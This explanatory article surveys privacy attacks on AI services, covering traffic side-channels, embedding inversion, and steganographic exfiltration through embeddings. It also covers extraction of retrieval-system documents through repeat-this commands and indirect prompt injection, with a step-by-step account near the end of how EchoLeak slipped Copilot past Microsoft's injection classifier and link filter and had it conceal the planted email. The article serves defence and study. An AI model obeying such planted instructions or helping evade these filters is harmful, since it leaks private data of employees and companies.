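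For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations they find with how many of their alarms are correct. The researchers also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, the attack could find 5–20% of those conversations for many models without any false alarms. In a million conversations, of which 100 were about money laundering, it would identify 5 to 20 of the people asking. That might be useful to a government looking for dissidents. However, the government would need to collect training examples for each topic and model, and the estimate of no false alarms comes from a limited set of questions.

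McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, sending tokens in groups and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Padding and fake packets use more bandwidth, and grouping makes the text appear less smoothly. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed response, and Mistral adopted a similar measure. Microsoft judged that, with its own fix, the attack was no longer a practical risk. Customers of a service without such protection can turn off streaming, which leaves an observer with only the total length of the answer and the time it took.

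## Turning stored embeddings back into text

Timing and packet sizes give an attacker only hints about a text. A stored embedding contains much more information, because the embedding model calculates it from the text itself. A human reader can't make sense of an embedding that is a list of 1,536 numbers. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) point out in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that companies often assume embeddings protect privacy.

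That assumption treats an embedding like a one-way hash. A cryptographic hash also turns a text into a fixed-length code, but changing one letter changes the whole code unpredictably, so someone guessing the text learns only whether a guess is exactly right. An embedding model is instead trained to give similar texts similar embeddings. A nearly correct guess therefore gets an embedding close to the stored one, and a thief can measure how close each guess is and improve it.

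An embedding is also large enough to hold a short text. GTR-base, an open embedding model, produces 768 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at 32 bits each. A passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 needs at most 480 bits. This capacity makes it possible for the model to preserve the wording, and experiments show that it often does.

### Guess, compare, correct

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which starts with a plausible guess at the text and corrects it. Trying every text isn't feasible, since 32 tokens allow about 10¹⁴⁴ combinations. To use vec2text, a thief needs the stolen embedding and a way to run the same embedding model on other texts. An ordinary account is enough to run a commercial model.

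1. The thief embeds millions of public passages to get pairs of text and embedding. At 2023 prices, OpenAI charged about $35 to embed five million passages of 70 tokens.
2. The thief trains one model on these pairs to write a first guess from an embedding.
3. The thief trains a second model, the corrector, to improve a guess. It receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess.
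4. The thief embeds the corrected guess, compares it with the target, and repeats the correction.

In symbols, e is the target embedding, xₜ is the guess after t corrections, and êₜ is that guess's embedding:

p(xₜ₊₁ | e) = Σ p(xₜ | e) × p(xₜ₊₁ | e, xₜ, êₜ)

The sum covers every possible current guess, which is too many to calculate, so vec2text follows only the most promising ones. If it follows eight guesses and writes eight corrections of each, it keeps the eight corrections, out of 64, whose embeddings are closest to the target.

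Morris and colleagues give an example in which the target was a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass:

| Round | Birth date | Birthplace | Occupation | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

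The third guess lacked only a comma. A similarity of exactly 1 confirms the text, because two different texts very rarely have the same embedding. The second guess scored 0.99 despite having the wrong day and town, so recovering the last details depends on very small differences between embeddings.

Vec2text's first guess was never exactly right on 32-token Wikipedia passages. After 50 rounds of correction, it had recovered 40.6% exactly, and following several guesses at once raised this to 92%. In a separate test, a corrector that could embed its own guesses and compare them with the target embedding recovered 52% of passages, while one that couldn't recovered 4.2%. Seputis and Langerak reran the published model in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) and recovered 94%.

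The method also works on sensitive text. Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of full names from embeddings of 32-token extracts of hospital notes. Other researchers had already replaced the patients' real names in these notes with invented ones. Seputis and Langerak tried the method on passwords from a 2015 leak, embedded with OpenAI's older model text-embedding-ada-002. Without special training on passwords, it recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones.

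### Longer passages

Exact recovery becomes much rarer as texts get longer, as in these results from Morris and colleagues for text-embedding-ada-002. Token overlap compares the tokens in the original and recovered texts, ignoring their order.

| Text | Average length | Recovered exactly | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96% |
| Web passages | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84% |
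| News articles | 128 tokens | Not reported | 51.5% |

Seputis and Langerak measured an overlap of only 36.4% on the news articles. They suspected that the original researchers had used different versions of the model and smaller samples.

The attack also works best on texts of the length it was trained on. In the rerun, the version trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly, so a thief would want to train on passages the same length as the victim's chunks.

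Neither study tested text longer than 128 tokens, while OpenAI's default chunk is 800 tokens. A thief is therefore unlikely to recover a whole contract word for word with this method, but may still recover names and subjects. Search queries, chat messages and agent memory notes are often short enough to be at much greater risk.

### Newer commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text to attack two newer commercial embedding models, from OpenAI and Mistral, with GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long (about one sentence). The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

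| Category | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The figures for GTR-base are far below the earlier 92%, mainly because this attack made at most five corrections and followed only one guess at a time. A more thorough attack would probably recover more from all three models.

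With 800 texts per category, sampling error is only about three or four percentage points, too small to explain the gap between 47.4% and 24.5%. The gap could still change if the researchers retrained the attack, since they trained it only once per model.

The health result is also weak evidence about medical records, because the texts were instructions that people might give a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "patient". Many may begin with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess without much help from the embedding. The researchers didn't run the attack with the wrong embeddings as a control, so they couldn't tell how much of the text the model had guessed and how much it had recovered from the embeddings.

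Training the attack on OpenAI's embedding model took about 62 hours on five GPUs. A thief has to train it only once to attack any database that uses the same model.

### What the thief must have

Several later attacks need less preparation or less access. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares most of the attacks in this table, but not vec2vec.

| Attack | Can the thief query the embedding model? | Other material needed | How it works |
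|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Yes | Many pairs of text and embedding, which the thief can make | Trains a model to guess and another to correct |
| ZSinvert | Yes | None | A language model proposes texts and keeps those with the closest embeddings |
| Zero2Text | Yes | None | A language model proposes texts, while the attack learns to translate between the victim's embeddings and the thief's own |
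| ALGEN | Yes | A small leaked set | Translates stolen embeddings into those of the thief's own model, which the thief has already learned to invert |
| TEIA | No | A small set of leaked pairs | Trains a substitute for the victim's embedding model |
| vec2vec | No | Only embeddings, without their texts | Translates them into another model's embeddings |

Accounts of ALGEN differ on whether the leaked set must include the texts. Raelijohn and colleagues list it as needing only the embeddings, but fitting its linear translation between two models' embeddings normally requires embeddings of the same texts from both. A thief can make these pairs by querying the victim's model, but without that access must find leaked texts with their embeddings.

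The attack is much weaker without access to the embedding model. Without that access, TEIA scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L for one set of OpenAI embeddings. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and a perfect copy scores 1.

Raelijohn and colleagues found a way to identify a search system's embedding model from its results, even if the company tries to keep the model secret. The attacker queries a system whose documents are public, then runs the same query on a private copy of the documents with each likely model. This rules out any model that retrieves a different set of documents.

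In a test with 13 open models and three documents per search, a single query could rule out every wrong model. This worked with 11 strings of random letters and with 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions. When the system returned only documents with a similarity above 0.5, the random strings stopped working, but 580 of the questions still worked. The attack fails if the right model isn't on the thief's list. It matters most for services such as medical search engines, where the documents are public but the users' questions are private.

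### When the text is stored beside the embedding

A thief often doesn't need to reconstruct text from embeddings because, as Wanger notes in *VectorSmuggle* (2026), the usual retrieval pipeline stores the source text in the same database. The security company Orca Security found medical records and unencrypted passwords in databases left open online, according to NHIMG's *Vector database exposure is turning AI data stores into breach paths*.

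Inversion matters when an attacker can get the embeddings but not the text. Some companies keep their documents on their own servers and send only embeddings to a hosted search service, which returns the identifiers of matching documents. Others delete the text to comply with data minimisation rules and keep only the embeddings. A company may also encrypt the text but leave the embeddings readable so that the database can search them.

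Storing the text separately from the embeddings is still worthwhile, because a thief who takes only the embeddings can recover only part of a long chunk. It does not replace deletion. If a company erases a short message at a customer's request but keeps the embedding, someone may later be able to reconstruct the message. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings access controls and retention limits that suit the original text.

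### Protecting embeddings without spoiling search

A defence has to hide the wording of a text while keeping the embeddings of similar texts close together. The methods below help only if the original text isn't stored with the embeddings.

**Noise.** Morris and colleagues added a random amount to every number in an embedding. At a typical size of 0.01, the noise reduced search quality by about 2%, while the score for reconstructed text fell to 13% of its original value. Noise ten times as large made search almost useless. Search can tolerate a little noise because it only has to rank the right documents above the others, whereas inversion depends on much finer differences, like those in the last rounds of the Nabo Gass example.

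The right amount of noise depends on the model, because the noise adds up across all the numbers in an embedding. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 numbers, noise of 0.01 per number has a total length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, so the noisy embedding has a similarity of about 0.96 with the original. With 3,072 numbers, the same setting lowers the similarity to about 0.87.

**Rounding.** Many databases already save space by rounding each number in an embedding to fit in 8 bits. Seputis and Langerak found that this reduced the reconstruction score by 57–68% on four datasets and 24% on a fifth, while search scores changed by no more than 2%. However, their attack was trained on unrounded embeddings. Wanger found that a similar kind of rounding preserved cosine similarities to three decimal places, so rounded embeddings probably still contain most of the information, and a thief could train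 an attack on them. Morris and colleagues warn that training on noisy embeddings might likewise weaken the defence of adding noise.

In **secret scaling**, the owner multiplies every embedding by a secret number. Search results don't change because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but a thief can undo the scaling by dividing each embedding by its length. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats scaling as no defence.

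**Secret rotation.** The owner can instead apply the same secret rotation to every embedding and query. For example, a rotation can change (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). The manager's question from the first section, (0.8, 0.6, 0), then becomes (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the price schedule, (0.6, 0.8, 0), becomes (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity is still 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the rotation doesn't reduce search quality.

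Dividing an embedding by its length doesn't undo a rotation, and a thief who doesn't know the rotation can't produce matching embeddings for new guesses. But a rotation is linear, so if each embedding has 1,536 numbers, a thief who knows the original embeddings of 1,536 suitable entries can calculate the rotation exactly. Someone who can add documents to the database could create those entries. Even without knowing the rotation, a thief can see which documents resemble each other.

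**Encryption that permits search.** Ordinary disk encryption protects the data on a stolen drive, but a running database decrypts the embeddings to compare them, so a thief with a database password can read them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A dot product uses only addition and multiplication, so the server can calculate encrypted similarity scores and return them to the customer, who holds the key. According to Morris and colleagues, other researchers proposed a similar method for comparing text embeddings privately in 2022.

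This kind of encryption should have little effect on the ranking, but it makes search much slower. A normal index is fast because it skips most of the collection. A server that can't read the scores can't determine which embeddings to skip, so it has to process them all, using much slower arithmetic. Revealing to the server which encrypted embeddings are close together would restore some of the speed, but would reveal the same pattern to a thief.

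**Shadow queries.** Feng and colleagues have a language model write ten short queries that a document could answer, then store the embeddings of those queries instead of the document's own. The database keeps them in random order, and a separate list links each one to its document. A thief who inverts a stored embedding recovers at best one of the queries.

The researchers compared this method with noise on ten datasets, using documents cut to 32 tokens and the published vec2text model. The table shows averages calculated from their results. Search quality is NDCG, which is higher when relevant documents rank near the top, and word overlap is ROUGE-1. Both run from 0 to 1.

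| Defence | Search quality | Word overlap between recovered text and document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Shadow queries | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Shadow queries, against a thief who knows the method | 0.42 | 0.34 |

In the last row, the thief gathers the stored embeddings that are most similar to one another, inverts them, and asks a language model to reconstruct the document. The comparison doesn't include a thief who had prepared for noise, so it favours noise in that respect.

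Search quality fell more than the average on some datasets. It dropped from 0.41 to 0.34 on a collection of arguments, though it rose on two other datasets. Shadow queries also need ten embeddings per document and a language model to write the queries.

The queries themselves can reveal information. On average, about 65% of a document's words appeared somewhere in its ten queries. A thief who also stole the list linking queries to documents would know which queries belonged together. A query such as "price agreed with Rotterdam supplier" would reveal that the agreement exists, even if it didn't give the price.

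### Hiding stolen data in embeddings

An insider can also use embeddings to carry data out of a company. Wanger considers a company that scans outgoing documents but not embeddings, where an employee can add entries to a vector database and read its backups. The employee makes small changes to the embeddings that encode the stolen data, and an accomplice with a copy of the database decodes them later. None of the seven vector databases Wanger surveyed checks by default whether someone has altered an embedding.

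The employee could copy the whole database, but a large transfer might set off an alarm. The employee could also invert the embeddings in a backup, but this recovers only text that was in the database, and often imperfectly. Hidden data can be anything, including an encryption key, and it comes out exactly.

Wanger tested two standard programs for spotting unusual data. Each program's score is how often it rated an altered embedding as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both easily detected noise large enough to change the embeddings noticeably, and one reached a perfect score. But they scored about 0.5 on slight rotations, both on five embedding models and, for one of those models, on two further collections with more than 26,000 chunks.

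However, slight rotations can't carry much data. One program scored about 0.92 when each embedding held 256 bytes and at least 0.99 at 512 bytes, though these results are rough because they come from only 68 chunks. At 256 bytes each, a million embeddings could carry 256 MB, enough for documents and passwords but far too little for the weights of a large model.

A thief who knows how the detector works can evade it more effectively. Wanger used that knowledge to make altered embeddings that looked more normal than clean ones, but did not test whether they could also carry hidden data.

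Wanger proposes VectorPin, a signing scheme to detect such changes. When the embedding model produces an embedding, the system hashes the embedding and its source text separately, then signs both hashes and the model's name with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the stored embedding. Even a slight rotation changes the hash, so the check fails.

VectorPin can't detect a change made before signing. This is a serious limit because the insider in Wanger's main scenario can write to the system that adds new entries. The scheme works only if a separate service signs each embedding before the insider can access it. It also fails if the thief steals the private key, and it can't detect changes made to the source document before embedding. A thief can move a valid signature to another record, along with its embedding and text, unless the signature includes the record's identifier.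 The check needs the exact original numbers, so it won't work on a database that keeps only compressed embeddings.

VectorPin does not prevent inversion, since the embeddings remain readable. It may help a thief slightly, because the signed record contains a plain hash of the source text. If that text follows a known template, the thief can hash every likely version and see which one matches.

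## Extracting a retrieval system's documents by asking questions

An ordinary user of a company assistant can copy documents without access to the database if they can get the model to repeat the retrieved chunks in its prompt. This requires only a login, whereas embedding inversion requires a stolen embedding.

Most attacks use a query that combines text on some subject, which determines which chunks the search returns, with a command telling the model to reproduce what it has just received. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) gives the example of a medical data store, where mentioning diabetes steers the search towards diabetic patients' records. The attacker then changes the subject, sends the same command again and collects text from another part of the store.

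The attack fails if the model refuses to repeat the confidential chunks that the search returns, or if it repeats only chunks the attacker already has. Agents add another obstacle. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent chooses which tool to use and then writes the search terms itself, so the attacker's wording may never reach the retriever.

### How far random questions get

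Suppose a store holds N chunks, each query returns k of them, and every chunk is equally likely to appear. A query then misses any given chunk with probability 1 − k/N, and q independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^q. The expected number of different chunks the attacker has seen is therefore:

chunks seen = N × (1 − (1 − k/N)^q)

These are the results for a store of 10,000 chunks that returns five per query:

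| Queries | Different chunks seen | New chunks from the next query |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,200 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 3,900 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 6,300 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 9,200 | 0.4 |

An attacker who never retrieved the same chunk twice would have the whole store after 2,000 queries.

Real searches return chunks less evenly than the formula assumes. A chunk on a common subject is close to many questions, while a chunk never appears if five others are always closer to the question. Suppose that half of the 10,000 chunks make up 90% of all results. After 2,000 queries the attacker has seen about 5,100 chunks instead of 6,300, and after 5,000 queries about 6,900 instead of 9,200, because most results come from the popular half and many are repeats.

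### Learning from the answers

The early attacks did nothing to avoid extracting the same documents again. In 2024, Shenglai Zeng and colleagues took their steering text from random web pages, and Zhenting Qi and colleagues took theirs from a fixed list of questions. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither attack used what it had already extracted to choose the next query. Adaptive attacks use that information to move away from parts of the store they have already copied.

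*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several generations of attack on a store of conversations between patients and doctors. Each attack had 250 queries, and each query returned three chunks, so none could retrieve more than 750 chunks.

| Attack | Source of the next query | Unique chunks, Llama 2 7B | Unique chunks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB (Zeng's group) | Random web text | 103 | 153 |
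| PIDE (Zhenting Qi's group) | Fixed list of questions | 208 | 375 |
| GEA | Text built to have a chosen embedding | 277 | 302 |
| RAGThief | Continuations of stolen passages | 316 | 395 |
| PirateRAG | Topics found in stolen passages | 445 | 486 |
| ALDEN | An estimate of which topics the store contains | 574 | 636 |

ALDEN groups the keywords in stolen text into topics and estimates how common each topic is in the store. It then chooses topics that are far apart and lowers the weight of those it has used often. Giving the attack the store's true mix of topics improved the results only slightly, so the estimate was already good.

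The ranking is more reliable than the counts. Counting repeats, Lyu and colleagues report totals above 1,000 for ALDEN, but 250 queries could have returned at most 750 chunks. They do not report what share of the store was recovered. If they indexed the full dataset of 200,000 conversations, 636 chunks would be about 0.3%.

Two other attacks leave out the command. In IKEA, the attacker asks ordinary questions about topics related to the store, favouring topics near those that have produced useful answers, and collects facts from the replies instead of copying passages. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RAGCRAWLER, which also uses ordinary questions but chooses them by building a map of everything collected so far. If the map contains fixes for two software faults but not for a third, the next question is how to fix the third.

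Yao and colleagues tested RAGCRAWLER on four stores of 1,000 documents, with 1,000 queries that each returned ten documents. On average, RAGCRAWLER reached 66.8% of the documents, IKEA 46.1% and RAGThief 9.6%, whereas the random formula predicts almost 100%. The difficulty varied greatly between stores. In a separate test with a higher query limit, RAGCRAWLER needed 568 queries to reach 70% of a collection of medical conversations and 4,040 to reach 70% of a collection of COVID-19 papers.

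Most of these adaptive attacks need a second language model to write the questions. SNAPRAG, by Coşğun and colleagues, works without one. It creates new queries by replacing words in a stolen passage until the result's embedding, computed with the attacker's own embedding model, is far enough from the embeddings of the original passage and earlier queries. In tests on five stores of 1,000 passages each, it recovered between 68.5% and 96.9% of each store with 1,000 to 2,000 queries.

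### Results that disagree

Coşğun and colleagues also reran older attacks. They tested two of them on the same collections as Yao and colleagues, with nearly the same set-up. Both teams used 1,000 documents, ten results per search, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,000 queries. They measured coverage, the share of documents that the search retrieved, counting only queries that produced a useful answer.

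| Attack and store | Coverage, Yao and colleagues | Coverage, Coşğun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RAGThief, COVID-19 papers | 13.1% | 86.2% |
| RAGThief, scientific papers | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| RAGCRAWLER, COVID-19 papers | 49.4% | 73.4% |
| RAGCRAWLER, scientific papers | 66.1% | 84.1% |

Small choices, such as the wording of the command or the version of the attack program, may explain much of this. In each study, the researchers' own attack performed best on both stores. A single paper's figure for a rival attack is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous that attack is.

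Coverage also overstates what an attacker gets from ordinary questions. It counts a document once the search retrieves it, even if the answer uses one sentence of it or none. When Coşğun and colleagues counted only passages that the attacker had recovered nearly word for word, RAGCRAWLER's result fell to 1% or less on every store. SNAPRAG's result stayed close to its coverage, because its command makes the model copy the text.

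The paraphrased answers still have some value. Yao and colleagues used what RAGCRAWLER extracted to build a substitute assistant and tested it on three of the stores. It answered between 38% and 53% of the test questions and declined the rest, so it would be a poor copy of a paid service but a good starting point for a competitor.

### Six attacks under equal conditions

The best evidence on which attacks work comes from *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six attacks developed by other researchers against four defences, using medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter texts and Pokémon articles. Five of the attacks used the same command, so differences in what they retrieved came from their steering text. The sixth, IKEA, has no command.

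Their retrieval score is the number of different documents retrieved divided by the total retrieved, including repeats. If 100 queries return five documents each and those 500 results include 150 different documents, the score is 30%. The score measures how well an attack avoids repeats, but not how much of the store it copies.

| Attack | Score, no defence | Score, with a similarity threshold | Does screening queries for extraction commands stop it? |
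|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% | Mostly |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% | Mostly |
| Text matched to embeddings of Wikipedia sentences | 56.9% | 28.7% | Mostly |
| DGEA, a form of GEA that avoids text already extracted | 60.9% | 24.0% | Mostly |
| CopyBreak, by RAGThief's developers | 26.5% | 22.4% | Mostly |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% | No |

Random sentences did worst because the language model kept writing similar ones. DGEA did best, but its score fell sharply when the attacker's embedding model differed from the victim's. Its queries are nonsensical strings of tokens, and a different model places them elsewhere in the embedding space. CopyBreak and IKEA use natural sentences, which worked about equally well with either model.

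The threshold removes weak matches from both the total and the count of different documents, so the score can rise while the number of documents falls. IKEA's higher score with the threshold therefore does not mean that it extracted more.

Stronger attacks are possible. When Qi and colleagues also required each new query to differ from earlier ones, all six scores improved, and IKEA's rose from 24.5% to 35.5%.

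Commercial models repeated retrieved text more faithfully than open ones, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the commercial models' skill at following instructions. Yao and colleagues found the opposite for RAGThief, which extracted nothing from GPT-4o mini. The phrasing of the command probably explains the difference, since Qi and colleagues found that some phrasings often triggered refusals and others rarely did.

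### Knowledge graphs

Some retrieval systems store facts as a graph instead of passages. Each entry links two things by a relation. For example, "agreed price" might link a supplier to an amount. Every answer names people or companies that the attacker can ask about next. Xu and colleagues list attacks that follow these links through the graph.

Graph entries are also concise. For the same amount of retrieved text, Qi and colleagues' attacks obtained more private information from a graph than from whole documents. They obtained the least from fixed-length chunks, partly because overlapping chunks repeat text.

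### Testing for a single document

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a document, or knows what it says, tries to find out whether the store contains it. If a clinic's assistant has a particular person's record, that person is probably a patient there, and the attacker learns this without extracting any of the record's text.

The Interrogation Attack tests whether a retrieval system holds a particular document by asking ordinary questions whose answers depend on it. If the attacker asks ten yes-or-no questions about details in the document, an assistant without it has to guess, and has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. An assistant that has the document and answers each question correctly 95% of the time has a 91% chance.

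The questions must be about details that appear nowhere else. If the model knows the answers from its training, or the store contains a similar document, a high score is only weak evidence that the store contains the document in question. People can also use membership inference to protect themselves. Xu and colleagues describe a method called S-RAG that tests whether a company has put someone's personal data into its store.

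### Defences and what they cost

**Similarity thresholds.** A minimum similarity score works well against DGEA, whose strange queries typically scored around 0.2 in Qi and colleagues' tests. It works less well against CopyBreak and IKEA, whose queries scored around 0.4 in the same tests. A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 made the search miss many documents honest users needed. The right value depends on the embedding model, so an operator has to test it on real questions.

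**Query screening.** A second model can read each query and reject those that try to extract documents. It easily detects commands, but has little to detect in an attack that doesn't use them. A detector that Yao and colleagues tested flagged only 1.07% of RAGCRAWLER's queries. Stricter screening would also reject legitimate requests, such as a lawyer asking for the full text of a clause.

Rewriting queries before the search can help an attacker retrieve more documents. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it raised the average coverage of the RAGThief attack from 15% to 58%, because it removed the command from the attacker's query and left a cleaner search query. Coverage here counts documents retrieved and doesn't measure how much of their text the model repeated.

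**Summarising.** The operator can have the model summarise the retrieved passages instead of quoting them. Qi and colleagues found that this reduced copying for every attack they tested. On Vietnamese medical questions, the overlap in wording between answers and documents fell from 100% to 4% for the random-token attack. On Chinese medical questions, it fell only from 61% to 36%.

Lyu and colleagues found that summarising barely reduced the number of chunks ALDEN extracted. The two teams applied summaries at different points and measured different things. A summary can also drop most of a record's wording while keeping the patient's name and diagnosis. Summarising makes the system less useful to people who need exact text, such as a dosage or a contract term.

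**Output filters.** Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, to check the model's input and output. It blocked between 1% and 41% of SNAPRAG's queries, depending on the store. The share recovered fell from 68.5% to 50.7% in the store where it blocked the most queries, and from 96.9% to 96.3% in the store where it blocked the fewest. Most of the blocks came from the input check.

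This was a weak test of output filtering, because Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, and a leaked passage about biology is not harmful in that sense. A filter could instead compare each answer with the retrieved chunks and block long matching passages. That would stop word-for-word copying but not paraphrase, and it would also stop the assistant from quoting documents at length, even to legitimate users.

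**Synthetic documents.** A company can replace its documents with rewritten versions and search only those, though it must also rewrite any documents it adds later. In tests on the Harry Potter and Pokémon stores, one such method, SAGE, protected documents better than summarising them or adding an instruction to the system prompt. Qi and colleagues estimated that rewriting would cost $217 for 112,000 medical conversations and about $6,100 for 517,000 company emails, and that each set would take more than ten days to process.

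Rewriting hides a document's wording but keeps its meaning. It can therefore protect the text of a licensed handbook, but a rewritten contract that still states the agreed price reveals it. If the rewriting changes the price, the assistant gives honest users the wrong answer.

**Differential privacy.** This is a mathematical limit on how much any one document can affect an answer. The system adds randomness so that, for any set of possible answers A:

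P(answer in A, with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in A, without it)

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The guarantee directly limits membership inference. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the store contains a document, one answer can raise that to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99% for ε = 5.

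The guarantee weakens with every question. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so 2,000 answers at 0.01 each total 20, which gives almost no protection. The guarantee also applies to each document separately, so the limit is ten times as loose for a patient who appears in ten documents. Xu and colleagues describe DP-SynRAG, which uses its whole privacy allowance once, to create a synthetic store. Users can then query that store any number of times without weakening the guarantee.

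Differential privacy makes answers about rare facts less accurate. If only one contract records what the company pays its Rotterdam supplier, a differentially private answer must be almost equally likely with or without that contract, so the assistant can't reliably give the price. Differential privacy works well for questions about patterns across many documents, such as which side effects patients often mention, but poorly for the lookups that most companies want from an assistant.

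### Forbidden documents and bulk copying

Extraction can give users documents they have no right to read, such as when a warehouse worker obtains salary records. The main defence is to check the user's permissions before any chunk enters the prompt, since the model can't repeat text it never received. The experiments above used pipelines that searched the whole store for every user, so their results apply to systems without that check.

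Permission checks don't stop a subscriber from copying an entire legal database, because the subscriber is allowed to read every document in it. Each question can also look normal. The evidence of copying is in the whole series of questions, which few defences examine. Of the 56 papers on defences that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only two dealt with leakage across many queries.

The operator's logs can record which chunks each account has retrieved, whereas the attacker has to infer this from the answers. An account that keeps reaching new parts of the store stands out more than one that returns to the same few subjects, though a new employee or a researcher may also read widely.

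Usage limits slow the copying. With a limit of 50 queries a day per account, 2,000 queries take 40 days from one account but two days from 20, so the operator also has to look for coordinated accounts, as model providers do to detect distillation. Price is little obstacle. Yao and colleagues cite a commercial search service that charges $20 per 1,000 requests.

The size of the store matters more. If each query returns five chunks, copying a million chunks takes at least 200,000 queries, even if no chunk is returned twice. The published attacks recovered large shares of stores that held only 1,000 documents. An attacker who wants only the documents about one customer or product needs far fewer queries, however large the store is.

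## Planted text that makes an assistant send data out

Permission checks stop employees from extracting documents they have no right to read, but they do not stop an outsider who gets an authorised employee's assistant to read the documents and send them out.

An outsider can use indirect prompt injection to make a company's assistant send data out. The outsider plants instructions in an email or other document that the company will index. If an employee's question retrieves this text along with private documents, the model may follow the instructions. The outsider never logs in, and the assistant searches with the employee's permissions, so every access check passes.

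The planted text first has to rank high enough in the search to enter the prompt, and for that an outsider only has to guess what the user might ask about. In the first section's example, the purchasing manager's question had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the two closest chunks were the Rotterdam price schedule, at 0.96, and an email about delivery dates, at 0.64. Suppose an outsider sends the manager an email about Rotterdam prices, with the embedding (0.96, 0.28, 0). Its similarity to the question is 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936, so it displaces the delivery email and enters the prompt with the price schedule.

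### Three conditions and several ways out

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists three conditions that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a channel for sending data out. An assistant that searches a company's files and inboxes meets the first two by design, because customers want answers that draw on both sources. Whether a thief can get any data therefore depends largely on whether the assistant has a channel for sending it out.

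The simplest channel is a web address, which can contain almost any text after the name of the site. If the model writes an address on the thief's site that ends with the agreed price, the thief's server records the price when any program requests that address, even if no page exists there. The employee has to click an ordinary link to send the request, but many applications request an image's address automatically when they display the answer.

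A web address usually holds at most a few thousand characters, so the planted instructions may tell the model to pick out the most sensitive details. Agents can send out more data. A tool that searches the web or runs code can send a request whose contents the model chooses, and an agent that can send email or share files can send a whole document.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards:

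1. Microsoft used a classifier to detect text containing instructions aimed at Copilot. The researchers worded their email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions to put confidential details into a web address in the answer.
3. Microsoft's output filter removed outside links written in the usual format. The researchers used an equivalent format that it did not recognise.
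4. The researchers had Copilot present the address as an image, so that the application would request it without a click.
5. The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, so the request went to Teams, which passed it on to the researchers' server.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. An employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything, but it worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that retrieved the email.

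The attack could steal anything in Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The context is the assembled prompt, so one answer could not leak a whole mailbox.

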